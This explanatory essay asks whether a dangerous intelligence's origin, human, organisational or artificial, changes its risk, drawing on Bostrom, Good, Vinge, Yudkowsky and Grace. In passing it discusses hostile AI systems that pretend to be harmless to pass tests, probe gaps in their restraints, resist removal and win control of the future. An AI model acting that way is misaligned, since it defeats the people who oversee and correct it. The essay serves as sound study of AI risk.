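# Does it matter whether a dangerous intelligence is human or artificial?

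## What does it mean to ask whether the origin of a dangerous intelligence matters?

Intelligence is, roughly, the ability to solve problems and reach goals. People and organisations have it, and some machines now have a good deal of it. Intelligence amplification, meaning any large increase in this ability, can happen in any of the three and might make it dangerous. Writers disagree about whether the danger depends on the origin of the intelligence, meaning whether it is a person, an organisation or a machine.

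Suppose an intruder breaks into a hospital's computer network, scrambles the patient records and forces the surgeons to cancel a week of operations. The intruder might be a gifted criminal working alone, a team inside a foreign intelligence agency, or an AI system that nobody had told to attack a hospital. The harm to patients is the same in each case, but the problem of preventing a second attack is quite different. A lone criminal has to sleep, wants to spend any ransom and fears prison. The agency's staff have little reason to fear prison, but they answer to a government that may fear retaliation. An AI system can't be imprisoned, but its developer can switch it off if the developer notices in time and no copy is running elsewhere.

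Naming the culprit therefore creates expectations about what it can do next, what it wanted and what might stop it. If investigators knew all of this instead of having to infer it, would it still matter which of the three had done it?

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers that no programmer wrote by hand. Training sets those numbers. A computer repeatedly runs the model on examples or tasks, scores the output and adjusts the numbers in the direction that would have improved the score. Developers choose the examples and the scoring but not the numbers, which they can interpret only a little, so they find out what a model will do largely by trying it. An agent is anything that acts in pursuit of a goal. A model becomes an AI agent when developers connect it to tools, such as a web browser, and let it take a series of steps towards a goal. Alignment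 is the match between what a system pursues and what the people it affects or serves want. The word comes from work on machines, but it also applies to people and institutions. An employee who pads his expenses is slightly misaligned with his employer, and a secret police force can be badly misaligned with the public.

### Routes to greater intelligence

The usual list of routes to superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes five: artificial intelligence, brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* gives his definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

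A brain emulation would be software, like an artificial intelligence, but it would reproduce a particular person's brain closely enough to think as that person does. This makes it hard to classify as either human or artificial.

The remaining routes start from living people. *SRG 4* (2014), the notes for one session of an online reading group on the book, summarises what Bostrom expects of each. Better nutrition brings modest gains. Genetic methods might bring large ones. Many rounds of embryo selection within a single generation, or the removal of the small mutations that every genome carries, could produce a population whose average member is cleverer than anyone who has yet lived. Bostrom is much less hopeful about brain-computer interfaces, because the health risks are substantial, the eyes and ears are already hard to improve on as channels into the brain, and the bottleneck probably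 lies elsewhere in the brain. Organisations become more capable when their members communicate better, have aligned incentives and pool what they know.

Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, reports that Bostrom considers AI the most plausible of the five routes and expects digital minds to end up with enormous advantages over biological ones. Yet *SRG 4* records his view that the choice of route might matter a lot even if the resulting abilities are similar. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), he called enhancing people first perhaps the most attractive path, but denied that this would let them keep up with machines. So the book that made the list familiar allows that origin might matter for some reason other than ability.

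### Amplified people and thinking machines before 1993

Writers had been considering the human and the mechanical routes side by side for decades. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), began by complaining that civilisation had outgrown its builders' understanding. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), he wrote that people instinctively respond by looking for a Napoleon or an Archimedes. He thought the search hopeless because few people score above 150 on intelligence tests and nobody scores above 200. He observed that the Romans might have tried to breed stronger slaves, but the real gain in physical power came with Watt, when people learned to direct forces outside their own muscles.

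To do the same for intelligence, Ashby needed a way to measure it, and he chose selection. Random scribbling will eventually produce any true equation, and the mathematician is the one who discards the rest. In Ashby's example, a man who knows two plumbers decides to telephone one of them, Green. That choice amounts to one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. His secretary then finds Green's number in a directory of 50,000, a selection of 15.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 50,000), so a small selection has led to a large one. The same thing happens when directors appoint a personnel manager or a gardener picks a sieve. The measure is the same whether the selector is a secretary, a manager or a machine.

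Ashby then imagined applying such a machine to society. The designer sets three conditions: fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and at least £500 a year for every family. The machine rejects one arrangement after another until it reaches one that meets them. Ashby's homeostat, a small working model of the idea, searched some 300,000 random settings for one that kept four needles steady at their central positions. He stressed that the designer had not foreseen in detail which settings would work. For Ashby, this was the device's appeal. It also illustrates the alignment problem, because some very unpleasant societies would meet all three conditions.

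Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, adopted Ashby's phrase for a different project. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) sought to improve the tools, language, methods and training through which people use their native intelligence, rather than raise that intelligence itself. He held that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of person and aids. To show how much the aids contribute, he tied a pencil to a brick and found that writing became slower and less precise.

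Engelbart's view complicates sorting intelligences by origin. If the criminal in the hospital case has an AI model write his code, the intruder is a combination of man and machine, and it is hard to say which part the intelligence belongs to. Most people would still call it a human crime because a human chose the target and could have called it off, but those reasons already concern goals and restraints.

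By 1964 the pairing had reached the business press. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, told *Fortune* readers that the computer was expanding human brainpower, that research on artificial intelligence was expanding the computer's own faculties, and that people were applying old Frankenstein-like fears to it. The following year, the statistician I. J. Good published the argument that later writers quote most. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any man in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion." The machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

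A commenter on *SRG 4* rewrote this passage with "person" in place of Good's "machine" and "improvement of people" in place of the design of machines. An ultraintelligent person could produce still better people, and so on, down to the condition about docility. Another participant thought the new version as good as the old, with the same caveats. One objection in the thread applies to both versions. A wasp could outdo all other wasps at everything wasps do and still be unable to build anything cleverer than itself. A different objection applies more strongly to the human version, since a person of superhuman general ability would still lack the time and memory to be an expert in every field at once. Where the substitution fails, then, it fails because of a limit on human ability.

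Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the clearest early comparison between amplified human intelligence and AI. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used "intelligence amplification" only for the route to superhuman intelligence through people, their computers and their networks. He had hoped to find this route clearly safer than AI, but admitted that he had not. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create a "rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans have evolved to see competition as deadly, and that a creature built from nothing might be more benign than one with "fang and talon" at its core. He was inferring an intelligence's goals from its origin, and tentatively favoured the machine.

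### The two positions

Some hold that once an observer knows an intelligence's abilities, goals and restraints, learning whether it is a person, an organisation or a machine adds nothing to the estimate of danger. Two of Bostrom's ideas, both of which Brundage explains, support this view. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to want some of the same things along the way, such as their own survival and more resources. Neither thesis specifies what the agent is made of. A dictator and a machine that both want to continue what they are doing have the same reason to resist removal.

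Others hold that origin shapes abilities, goals and restraints too strongly to ignore. The orthogonality thesis supports their view equally well. Brundage illustrates the thesis with an agent of Einstein's intelligence whose final goal is to count the blades of grass in a yard for the rest of his life. He grants that this is implausible in a human, but notes that the maker of an artefact can mix and match knowledge and goals. If human goals tend to be similar while machine goals could be almost anything, it is worth knowing which kind of mind one is dealing with. Restraints also depend on origin, because prisons, wages and reputations work on creatures with bodies, needs and neighbours.

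Both sides appear in *Biological superintelligence*, a forum discussion of whether superhuman people would be a safe alternative to AI. One participant objected that very powerful humans already show the same problem, and asked readers to imagine a dictator who lives forever. The reply was that such a ruler would be bad but would still meet the low standard some set for AI alignment, a real chance that anybody survives. The objection concerns what power does regardless of who holds it, while the reply relies on a guess about what humans, even terrible ones, are likely to want.

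### Origin as evidence

The positions are compatible, which we can show using conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the chance that something is true given that something else is. For example, the chance of rain given a dark sky differs from the chance of rain on a day we know nothing about.

What follows is an illustration with invented figures. Agents A and B differ in origin and have the same abilities, enough to do serious harm. Agent A has a 1% chance of having hostile goals, and agent B a 10% chance. If A is hostile, the restraints on it fail with a chance of 5%; if B is hostile, they fail with a chance of 50%. Harm occurs when an agent is hostile and its restraints fail, so for each origin

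P(harm | origin) = P(hostile | origin) × P(restraints fail | hostile, origin).

This gives 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 0.05%, for A and 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05, or 5%, for B. An observer who knows only the two agents' origins should consider B a hundred times as dangerous as A. The gap between the two estimates narrows as the observer learns more about the agents.

| What the observer knows | Risk from A | Risk from B | Ratio |
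|---|---|---|---|
| Origin only | 0.05% | 5% | 100 |
| Origin, and that the agent is hostile | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| Origin, and that the agent is hostile and unrestrained | 100% | 100% | 1 |

The difference disappears in the last row. People who call origin irrelevant are describing that row, and people who call it decisive are describing the top one, so both camps can accept the whole table. Origin is evidence about danger, but it affects danger only through abilities, goals and restraints. Motor insurers treat a driver's age in much the same way. They charge young drivers more because they cannot see how carefully each one drives, and age loses its importance once they can.

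The 5% and the 50% can be multiplied only if both are failure rates for hostile agents. A hostile agent looks for the gaps in its restraints, so a rate measured on well-behaved agents will be too low.

It is harder to say how often anyone reaches the bottom row, because goals are hidden and observers have to infer them from behaviour. Suppose, again with invented figures, that every harmless agent passes a test and one hostile agent in five passes by pretending to be harmless. Passing cuts the chance that A is hostile from 1% to about 0.2%, and the chance that B is hostile from 10% to about 2.2%. Both look much safer, but B is still about eleven times as likely as A to be hostile. If B's kind is also better at pretending, passing is even weaker evidence that B is harmless. Origin keeps most of its value as evidence unless observers are nearly certain of an agent's goals, and this is the best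 argument for refusing to set it aside. The argument does not show which kind of intelligence is A and which is B. Vinge's remark about fang and talon would make the amplified human B, at least as far as goals go.

We therefore need to compare the abilities, goals and restraints of human and artificial intelligences. Restraints are anything that would stop an intelligence that meant harm, such as laws, locks, rivals, colleagues who refuse to help, or an off switch. Vinge doubted that restraints would last on a superhuman machine, because rules strict enough to be safe would also make it less capable, and competition would favour versions without them. A company under pressure from its rivals has a similar motive to drop its own rules.

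An intelligence's goals include what it wants and how much it cares about everything else it affects along the way. They also include corrigibility, the willingness to be corrected, overruled or shut down by those responsible for the system, although restraints on a very capable agent may hold only as long as it has some of that willingness.

In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from what they call techne, the wider power to solve problems with the help of technology. Human intelligence has changed little over history, while human techne has grown a great deal and varies more from person to person. They infer that machines would need a long time to overtake human techne, and that human organisations could keep control of AI in the meantime. Bostrom takes nearly the opposite view. He suspects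 that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is small compared with the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. Much of the disagreement arises because Bostrom compares single minds, while Jebari and Lundborg compare minds together with everything they have to work with, which for a human includes other people.

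## Can an organisation of people match what a machine intelligence could do?

People get most of what others can offer them through organisations. Boeing can design an airliner and a government can fight a war, which no person could do alone. If organisations can do whatever a machine intelligence could do, then we learn little about an intelligence's abilities from knowing it is a machine, and any extra danger must come from its goals or from weak restraints. If organisations can't, we want to know which abilities they lack and whether better management could supply them.

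### Three forms of superintelligence

*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises the three ways he says an intellect can be superhuman. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. In Bostrom's example, a brain emulation running 10,000 times faster than a brain reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon (organism.earth, *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s*). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice can't, much as humans can do things that other animals can't.

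AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, points out that of the three forms of superintelligence, organisations come closest to the collective one. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because both jobs split into parts that individual people can do at the same time. Hiring more people doesn't bring it closer to the other two forms, speed and quality. No number of employees will ever write an operating system in a minute, and AISafety.info doubts that ten thousand average physicists would have invented general relativity in Einstein's place.

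Even the label "collective superintelligence" doesn't quite fit organisations. Bostrom reserves it for a system that vastly outperforms every existing thinking system across many general domains. Existing organisations are among the systems it would have to outperform, so no company or state can meet that standard today, however far it outperforms its own staff. The standard also changes over time, since present-day humanity comes close to superintelligence by the standards of the Ice Age. The label is therefore a poor guide to what an organisation could do against a machine, and comparing them task by task is more useful.

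*Superintelligence 5* uses a theft from Target, an American chain of shops, to show how slowly organisations think compared with their members. If somebody steals chewing gum, an employee can respond as fast as anyone defending his own gum. The company's intelligence contributes only what managers worked out beforehand, perhaps over months, about who should stand where and what that person should do. When something happens that nobody planned for, Target's response is about as intelligent as the employee who is there.

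### Companies as artificial agents

Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, thinks that corporations, governments, churches and unions are artificial intelligences that have been living among us for a long time. He borrows a leading AI textbook's definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A corporation meets this definition. It owns property, signs contracts, sets goals and makes plans to reach them. It keeps some of its knowledge in databases and memos, and most of it in the minds and skills of its members. It reasons partly through fixed procedures and partly by checking a member's proposal against the organisation's priorities before anybody acts on it.

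Kuipers argues that a corporation is an intelligent agent distinct from the people inside it. His example is Apple, which fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. This would have been impossible if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent. He compares the struggle among Apple's managers to the way neurons excite and inhibit one another until one signal dominates. A large company can also outlive all its members, and its money can compound for longer than a human lifetime, which gives it an economic advantage over them.

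Kuipers says a corporation has no imagination of its own, meaning the ability to envision something that does not yet exist. At Apple, Jobs supplied it. Kuipers thought computers were equally far behind people in this respect, but that judgment has held up less well for computers than for corporations.

*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, a forum post, goes further than Kuipers and describes many organisations as already superhuman. It quotes an objection from Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on AI risk. He said that superintelligence means being at least as good as people at nearly everything they do, and that organisations aren't usually the best at composing novels or proving theorems. He added that each brain in an organisation has to fit inside a skull, whereas an AI could fill a warehouse. The post replies that we should judge an organisation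 only on the skills its goals require, and that many organisations have warehouses full of computers. The second reply is weaker than it seems, because if the computers do the thinking, the organisation matches a machine intelligence only by containing one.

### Yudkowsky's comparison

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superintelligence, compares the abilities of corporations and superintelligences one by one in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. He grants that corporations, because they consist of people, can reason about any field, understand the wider situation they are in, and model other people well enough to deceive them. He also grants that they far exceed any individual on tasks that many people can do in parallel. For example, the best airliner Boeing can design is likely to be far superior to the best that one of its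 engineers could design alone.

His contrasting case is the board game Go in 2010, when no program could beat the best players. If a company the size of Microsoft had to play a game of Go, it could let its strongest player choose the moves, but it would probably not play much above that person's level, and so would lose to the world champion.

Yudkowsky also argues that corporations are not efficient in either of two technical senses. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to an observer if the observer can't find any predictable error in its estimates, just as an ordinary investor can't tell whether a share price is too high or too low. It is instrumentally efficient if the observer can't find a better way to achieve its goals. Outsiders can often see a better strategy than the company's own, and its share price often falls after it does something stupid. The table compares his verdicts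 on corporations with what he thinks a superintelligent machine might do.

| Ability | Corporation | Superintelligent machine |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning across fields, strategy, deception | Has them through its members | Has them, possibly far beyond human level |
| Work that divides into parallel parts | Far better than any individual | Can add perfectly cooperative copies of itself |
| Work that needs a single mind | About as good as its best member | Can run one much bigger mind |
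| Speed of thought | That of its members | Can be much faster |
| Improving its own basic algorithms | Barely possible | Possible, with gains that may build on each other |

Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy resembles Go more than it resembles airliner design. In his view, corporations are usually worse strategists than their cleverest employee, and often seem worse than their own chief executive. If he is right, this matters more than anything in the table, because an organisation in conflict with a machine would need strategy above all. But he offers this as an observation and gives no measurements. It also doesn't settle whether the limited harm corporations have done refutes the case for AI danger, since that depends on much besides ability.

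A company later got round this limit by building a machine that could play Go at a superhuman level. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history. Bostrom allows for this by distinguishing what a form of superintelligence can do directly from what it can do indirectly. He thinks each of the three forms could eventually produce the others, so in the long run all three could do the same things. If so, an organisation of people might be able to do anything a machine could, given enough time to build the machine.

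### Kasparov against the World

Yudkowsky also cites a real chess game from 1999, in which Garry Kasparov, the world's highest-rated player, played White over the internet against anyone who wanted to vote on Black's moves. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries joined this World Team. Each turn lasted two days. Kasparov had twelve hours to move, four young analysts had twelve to write recommendations, the World Team had eighteen to argue and vote, and the organisers took six to check the votes. The World Team played the move with the most votes, even without a majority.

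Microsoft, the host, feared a one-sided game because Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters in 1996. This time the voters had the analysts, a bulletin board, chess software and the help of several clubs, including a group of Russian grandmasters. One of the analysts, Irina Krush, the fifteen-year-old US women's champion, gathered everyone's suggestions and refutations into a single tree of possible continuations. On move 10 the World played a new move of hers that made the outcome uncertain. The voters then followed her advice on every move up to the fiftieth, sometimes against the advice of all three other analysts. Players much stronger than Krush began sending her their ideas so that she would include them.

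Later computer analysis proved that the position after move 50 was a draw with best play. The World lost the draw on move 54, when Krush and others on the bulletin board recommended giving up a pawn. The other three analysts had all suggested moves that would have kept the draw. On move 58 an email mix-up delayed Krush's advice and a weaker move won the vote, but the game was already lost. On move 59 disgruntled voters pushed a deliberate blunder to the top of the poll, and Microsoft threw out the result because of ballot stuffing. Kasparov announced a forced checkmate after his sixty-second move, and on 22 October, four months after the start, 51% of the voters chose to resign.

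The World lost, but it did far better than the voters of 1996, and Kasparov wrote that he had never put so much effort into any other game. He also had two advisers, and he admitted afterwards that he had read the World's discussions throughout. A well-organised crowd can evidently play close to the level of a world champion. One game can't establish that no crowd could play better than that, but the losing move suggests an obstacle. The analysts had offered two good moves, but the voters chose a bad one because they trusted the person who had usually been right.

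### The best of many ideas

We can use statistics to estimate how much an organisation gains by collecting ideas and keeping the best one. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, so that about two thirds of ideas lie within one standard deviation of the average. The organisation asks N people for one idea each, independently, and a judge picks the one that seems best. The table gives the expected quality of the chosen idea, in standard deviations above the average, first with a perfect judge and then with a judge whose errors are as large as the real differences between ideas.

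| People asked | Perfect judge | Unreliable judge |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| 8 billion | 6.4 | 4.5 |

Increasing a group from one person to a hundred raises the quality of its best idea by 2.5 standard deviations. The next hundredfold increase adds about 1.3, and the one after that about 1.0. If a mind's average idea were five standard deviations above the human average, that idea would match the best one from a million people.

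Judgement also matters more than numbers. A million people with the unreliable judge do worse than ten thousand with the perfect one. Ashby measured intelligence by the power to select, and an organisation can select only as well as the people making the choices. During the match between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, an expert commentator thought one of AlphaGo's most famous moves was a mistake. A committee of human players would probably have rejected that move if anyone had proposed it.

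The table overestimates human organisations in one respect, because people with the same schooling and colleagues tend to have similar ideas. If the quality of their ideas has a correlation of 0.75, where 1 means the ideas always succeed or fail together, the spread in quality shrinks by half (the square root of 1 − 0.75 is 0.5). The best of a hundred ideas is then only about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean.

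### The part of a job that nobody can share

Organisations gain more by dividing work than by collecting ideas. Work is parallel when people can do its parts at the same time, as when ten clerks each add up a tenth of a long column of figures. It is serial when each step needs the result of the one before. If a fraction s of a job is serial, and N equally good workers share the rest without wasting any time, the job gets faster by a factor of

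speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N).

Adding workers speeds up only the parts of a job that can be done in parallel, a limit engineers call Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Suppose a job would take one person 1,000 hours, and 10% of it is serial, meaning that its steps must be done one after another. A thousand workers can finish the 900 hours of parallel work in 54 minutes, but the serial work still takes 100 hours. The whole job takes 100.9 hours, a speed-up of about 9.9, and no number of workers can raise that above 10.

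A single mind that works ten times faster than a person finishes the same job in 100 hours, slightly sooner than the thousand workers, because it also speeds up the serial part. A thousand such minds would finish in about 10 hours, which no number of ordinary people could do.

This assumes that the serial part is thinking. If the 100 hours are spent waiting for cells to grow or concrete to set, the fast mind working alone needs 190 hours, and the thousand people finish much sooner. A machine's speed advantage is therefore largest in work such as mathematics and programming, and much smaller in work that is often held up by physical processes.

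Neither calculation includes the time and effort that communication takes. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one participant claimed to have counted significant advances per scientist from four lists and found that the number fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He guessed the number of scientists had grown about as much, so that total output had stayed flat. He blamed organisation, because scientists can keep up with only a small part of what others publish.

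Others thought that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. A researcher on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, said that the experiments worth publishing had gone from fairly simple to extremely hard within years. He also doubted that science would progress as fast if it were cut back to its size in the 1700s. The counts had not been published, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart. But under either explanation, doubling the number of scientists produces much less than twice as much science.

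### Whether groups have an intelligence of their own

If poor organisation holds groups back, a group that works well together ought to do well at many different tasks. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley et al., 2010) tested this on 699 people in groups of two to five. The groups solved puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements and negotiated. Those that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, as individuals do in intelligence tests, and a single statistical factor accounted for much of the variation in scores. This factor was only weakly related to the average intelligence of a group's members or to that of its cleverest member. Groups scored higher when their members were good at reading emotions, when they shared the talking evenly, and when they included more women.

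Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found nearly the opposite in *Smart Groups of Smart People* (2017), based on three studies of 312 people. Individual IQ explained about 80% of the differences between groups, and neither turn-taking nor the number of women had the predicted effect. In the same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed published data and judged the support for a general factor weak. Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, pooled 22 studies covering 1,356 groups in *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (2021). They found the factor again, and how a group worked together predicted it better than its members' individual skill did.

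The dispute over Woolley's collective intelligence factor is about why some small groups outperform others. Even if Woolley is right, a group that scores high on this factor can't necessarily do things that none of its members could understand. A group of five people is also a poor model of an organisation as large as a ministry.

### What a digital mind would add

Bostrom's case for machines begins with hardware. *Superintelligence 5* gives his figures: electronic components are ten million times faster than neurons and can communicate about two million times faster, and a computer can be larger than a skull. A digital mind wouldn't necessarily think ten million times faster than a person, because its speed depends on how much computation thinking requires. Sotala, who has catalogued the advantages of digital minds, cites an estimate for brain emulations of between 10^18 and 10^25 basic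 arithmetical operations per second, a ten-million-fold range. He counts as an advantage only the hardware beyond what a machine needs to equal one human brain, but a machine's owner can keep adding more.

Copying would change organisations most. It takes decades to bring up and train a surgeon, and her children don't inherit her skill. A copy of a digital surgeon would know everything the original knew. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* adds that large human groups waste much of their effort because their members never want quite the same thing, as the World Team found on move 59. A "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid most of that waste. Kuipers observes that corporations can also multiply, split and merge with ease. But founding a second company doesn't copy the first one's engineers, so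 someone still has to hire more.

Copying is already routine for AI models, since a model is a set of numbers that many computers can run at once. But copying helps much more with dividing work than with finding the best idea, because identical minds tend to make identical mistakes. A hundred copies are therefore like a hundred people who tend to have the same ideas.

Some digital minds might also share memories directly, so they wouldn't need the meetings and reports that people use to pass on what they know. Engineers could edit these minds easily and undo a change that failed. Engineers could also add specialised software for tasks that people have to reason through slowly, as the brain has dedicated machinery for vision. Editing today's models is cruder, because developers understand little of what the models' parameters do.

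The last advantage is a machine's ability to improve its own basic algorithms. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on software, so anyone who expects an explosion from machines but not from companies needs to explain why. Yudkowsky's explanation, in the Arbital comparison, is that almost all of a corporation's intelligence sits in human brains, which the corporation can't redesign. Attempts at something similar tend to produce bureaucracy. Few companies even use internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on future events and the prices pool what they know, perhaps because the forecasts embarrass overconfident managers. A machine could work on the algorithms themselves, and if each improvement made the next one easier, a project two months ahead of its nearest rival might turn that into an enormous lead. It is uncertain how much easier each improvement would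 make the next, and the comparison with corporations can't settle that.

### Society as the source of human power

All of these advantages matter only if better thinking brings power. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that an individual's intelligence brings very little power. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average American of this century who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is more powerful because countless other people made discoveries and passed them on, and because banks, markets and the internet let him coordinate with strangers. Grace adds that even within one society, geniuses live much like everybody else.

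We should not expect a machine slightly cleverer than a person to achieve what a society achieves. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took 100,000 people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a famously intelligent mathematician. Grace writes that anyone who expects one slightly superhuman mind to produce even better weapons is off by a factor of about 100,000.

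That seems right for a single mind, but a digital mind can be copied. A hundred thousand copies working at ten times human speed could do three years of the project's thinking in less than four months, though they would still have to wait for the factories, where much of the project's labour went. Grace accepts that many AI systems together could outdo a large number of people, and guesses that they would be better than humans at absorbing written knowledge and at coordinating. Her comparison still rules out sudden dominance by a single, mildly superhuman machine, but for a large population of copies it mainly shows how much hardware they would need.

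Another part of her argument applies to any number of copies. People draw on society's power through jobs, wages, legal rights and reputations, and a machine may have none of these. If its owners sell its work, they collect the money. People also learn some unwritten knowledge through habit and apprenticeship, although machines might learn it too if people gave them the same opportunities.

Better thinking also helps more with some tasks than others. Nobody can improve on perfect play at noughts and crosses, and a brilliant designer can't make a fork twice as good. Chaotic systems such as the weather may stay unpredictable to any mind. In a contest, though, a player only has to be better than the opponent. Grace guesses that overall there is a lot of room to improve on human performance, but calls this an open question.

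Grace also objects to comparing future machines with unaided people. An AI agent that made art would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022 using that year's software. If people keep getting every new ability as a tool, independent AI agents may never get far ahead. The competition would then be between Engelbart's system of person and aids and a machine with the aids built in. The machine would still have some advantages. Some abilities might not be available as tools, and an agent can keep its final goal in mind at every step. It can also use its own abilities more smoothly than a person can use a calculator. Grace thinks this last advantage matters mostly for brief, fast, unimportant tasks, since a short delay hardly affects a large decision.

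The serial limit suggests that small delays can add up. If deciding and checking take a person 10% of the time that a job used to need, the job can become at most ten times faster, even if AI tools do everything else instantly. A fully automated rival doesn't have this limit. People with tools might keep pace in a field that depends on a few large decisions but fall behind in one that needs thousands of small decisions in sequence. Employers might still prefer the slower arrangement because, as Grace notes, they can't be sure what an AI agent values or how it will behave.

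### When more AI agents stop helping

Experimenters can now test whether large groups of AI agents avoid the problems of large groups of people. Shaw, in *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, describes a test at NTT Research, part of the Japanese telecommunications group NTT, with groups of 4 to 128 agents. Each agent saw only one piece of a flag, and the group had to identify the country by exchanging messages. Average accuracy rose up to 16 agents and then declined. In one run, a group of 16 reached the right answer, while a group of 64 split between two countries. Additional agents brought more evidence for the right answer, but they could also give a wrong answer enough supporters to persist.

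These agents all had the same task and no careers to protect, but sharing a goal was not enough to make them agree. The best teams of eight mixed two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, rather than using only one. GPT-4o stuck more firmly to its observations, while GPT-5.4 considered other interpretations more.

The evidence is thin. It comes from one artificial task and a company's summary of a paper still under review, and stronger models have since appeared. Shaw warns that the peak of 16 is specific to the task, the models and how those models communicated.

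Machines can cooperate in far larger numbers when they don't have to agree. A commenter on *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* gave the example of the internet's directory of addresses, which spreads its work over many computers and loses little efficiency as it grows. Another replied that not every problem can be divided so easily, and that the speed of light limits how quickly distant computers can work together.

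The NTT team also tried a hierarchy, in which GPT-4o agents reported what they saw to a manager that gave the final answer. This produced the best result when the manager was GPT-5.4, but did much worse when the manager was GPT-4o. Krush had a similar position in the World Team, and the game depended on her judgement as well as on the voters' ideas. A human organisation can only fill that position with the best person it can find, whereas an organisation of machines can install a better model as soon as somebody builds one.

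## Companies and states have not destroyed humanity, so why would machines?

Companies such as Boeing can do things that no individual can, and they pursue goals that few outsiders share, yet most people live alongside them without fearing extinction. Grace thinks this should trouble anyone who finds the usual case for AI catastrophe convincing, because nearly the same case applies to companies.

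### The argument with companies in it

Grace summarizes the usual argument for AI risk in three steps. Superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, meaning they steer events towards some outcome. Their goals will probably be so bad for people that the resulting future would be worth about as little as an empty universe. Systems with such goals will probably win control of the future. She then rewrites the argument with corporations in place of AI systems.

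| Step | Why it might hold for AI systems | Why it might hold for corporations |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Buyers want systems that get results | Investors want companies that get results |
| Badly aimed | Nobody can specify human values exactly, and training may instil goals that nobody intended | Nobody can specify human values exactly, and a company that only maximises revenue may do well for years before the harm is obvious |
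| Able to win | Superhuman ability brings control, either suddenly or by the slow build-up of money and power | Superhuman ability does the same |

A couple of the supporting reasons don't apply to corporations, since nobody trains a corporation the way developers train a model, but Grace doesn't think the argument depends on them. If all three steps held, corporations would very probably ruin the future. She accepts that they cause real problems, but people don't generally consider those problems a threat to human survival. So at least one step must fail for corporations, and anyone who defends the usual case has to explain which step fails and why it doesn't also fail for machines.

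Grace suggests some explanations. The people inside a corporation may be able to rein it in, or it may not be clever or coherent enough, where being coherent means consistently pursuing one set of goals. Yudkowsky adds on Arbital that every corporation has to deal with others as strong as itself. Grace objects that the usual case mentions none of this, which makes the case incomplete but doesn't show that its conclusion is false. She still considers existential risk from AI (the risk of extinction or an equally permanent disaster) a reasonable concern, and denies only that disaster is overwhelmingly likely.

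### What might separate a company from a machine

The standard hypothetical example of a machine with a badly chosen goal is the paperclip maximiser, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which would use people as raw material. Yudkowsky points out that even a tobacco company is made up of humans, who might object to being turned into paperclips. He can imagine a board of directors manoeuvring itself into doing this anyway, but companies rarely act against the private interests of all their managers, staff and owners. Executives also worry about going to prison. A company might profit from having a rival's chief executive assassinated, but the employee who arranged the killing would run most of the risk and see little of the money.

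Tobacco companies also show the limits of this protection. Yudkowsky cites them as companies that behave psychopathically towards the outside world, and they never ran out of staff. Employees who would certainly refuse to be killed were still willing to sell cigarettes to strangers. Having human employees makes a company very unlikely to kill everybody, since the employees would die too, but it does much less to protect people they will never meet.

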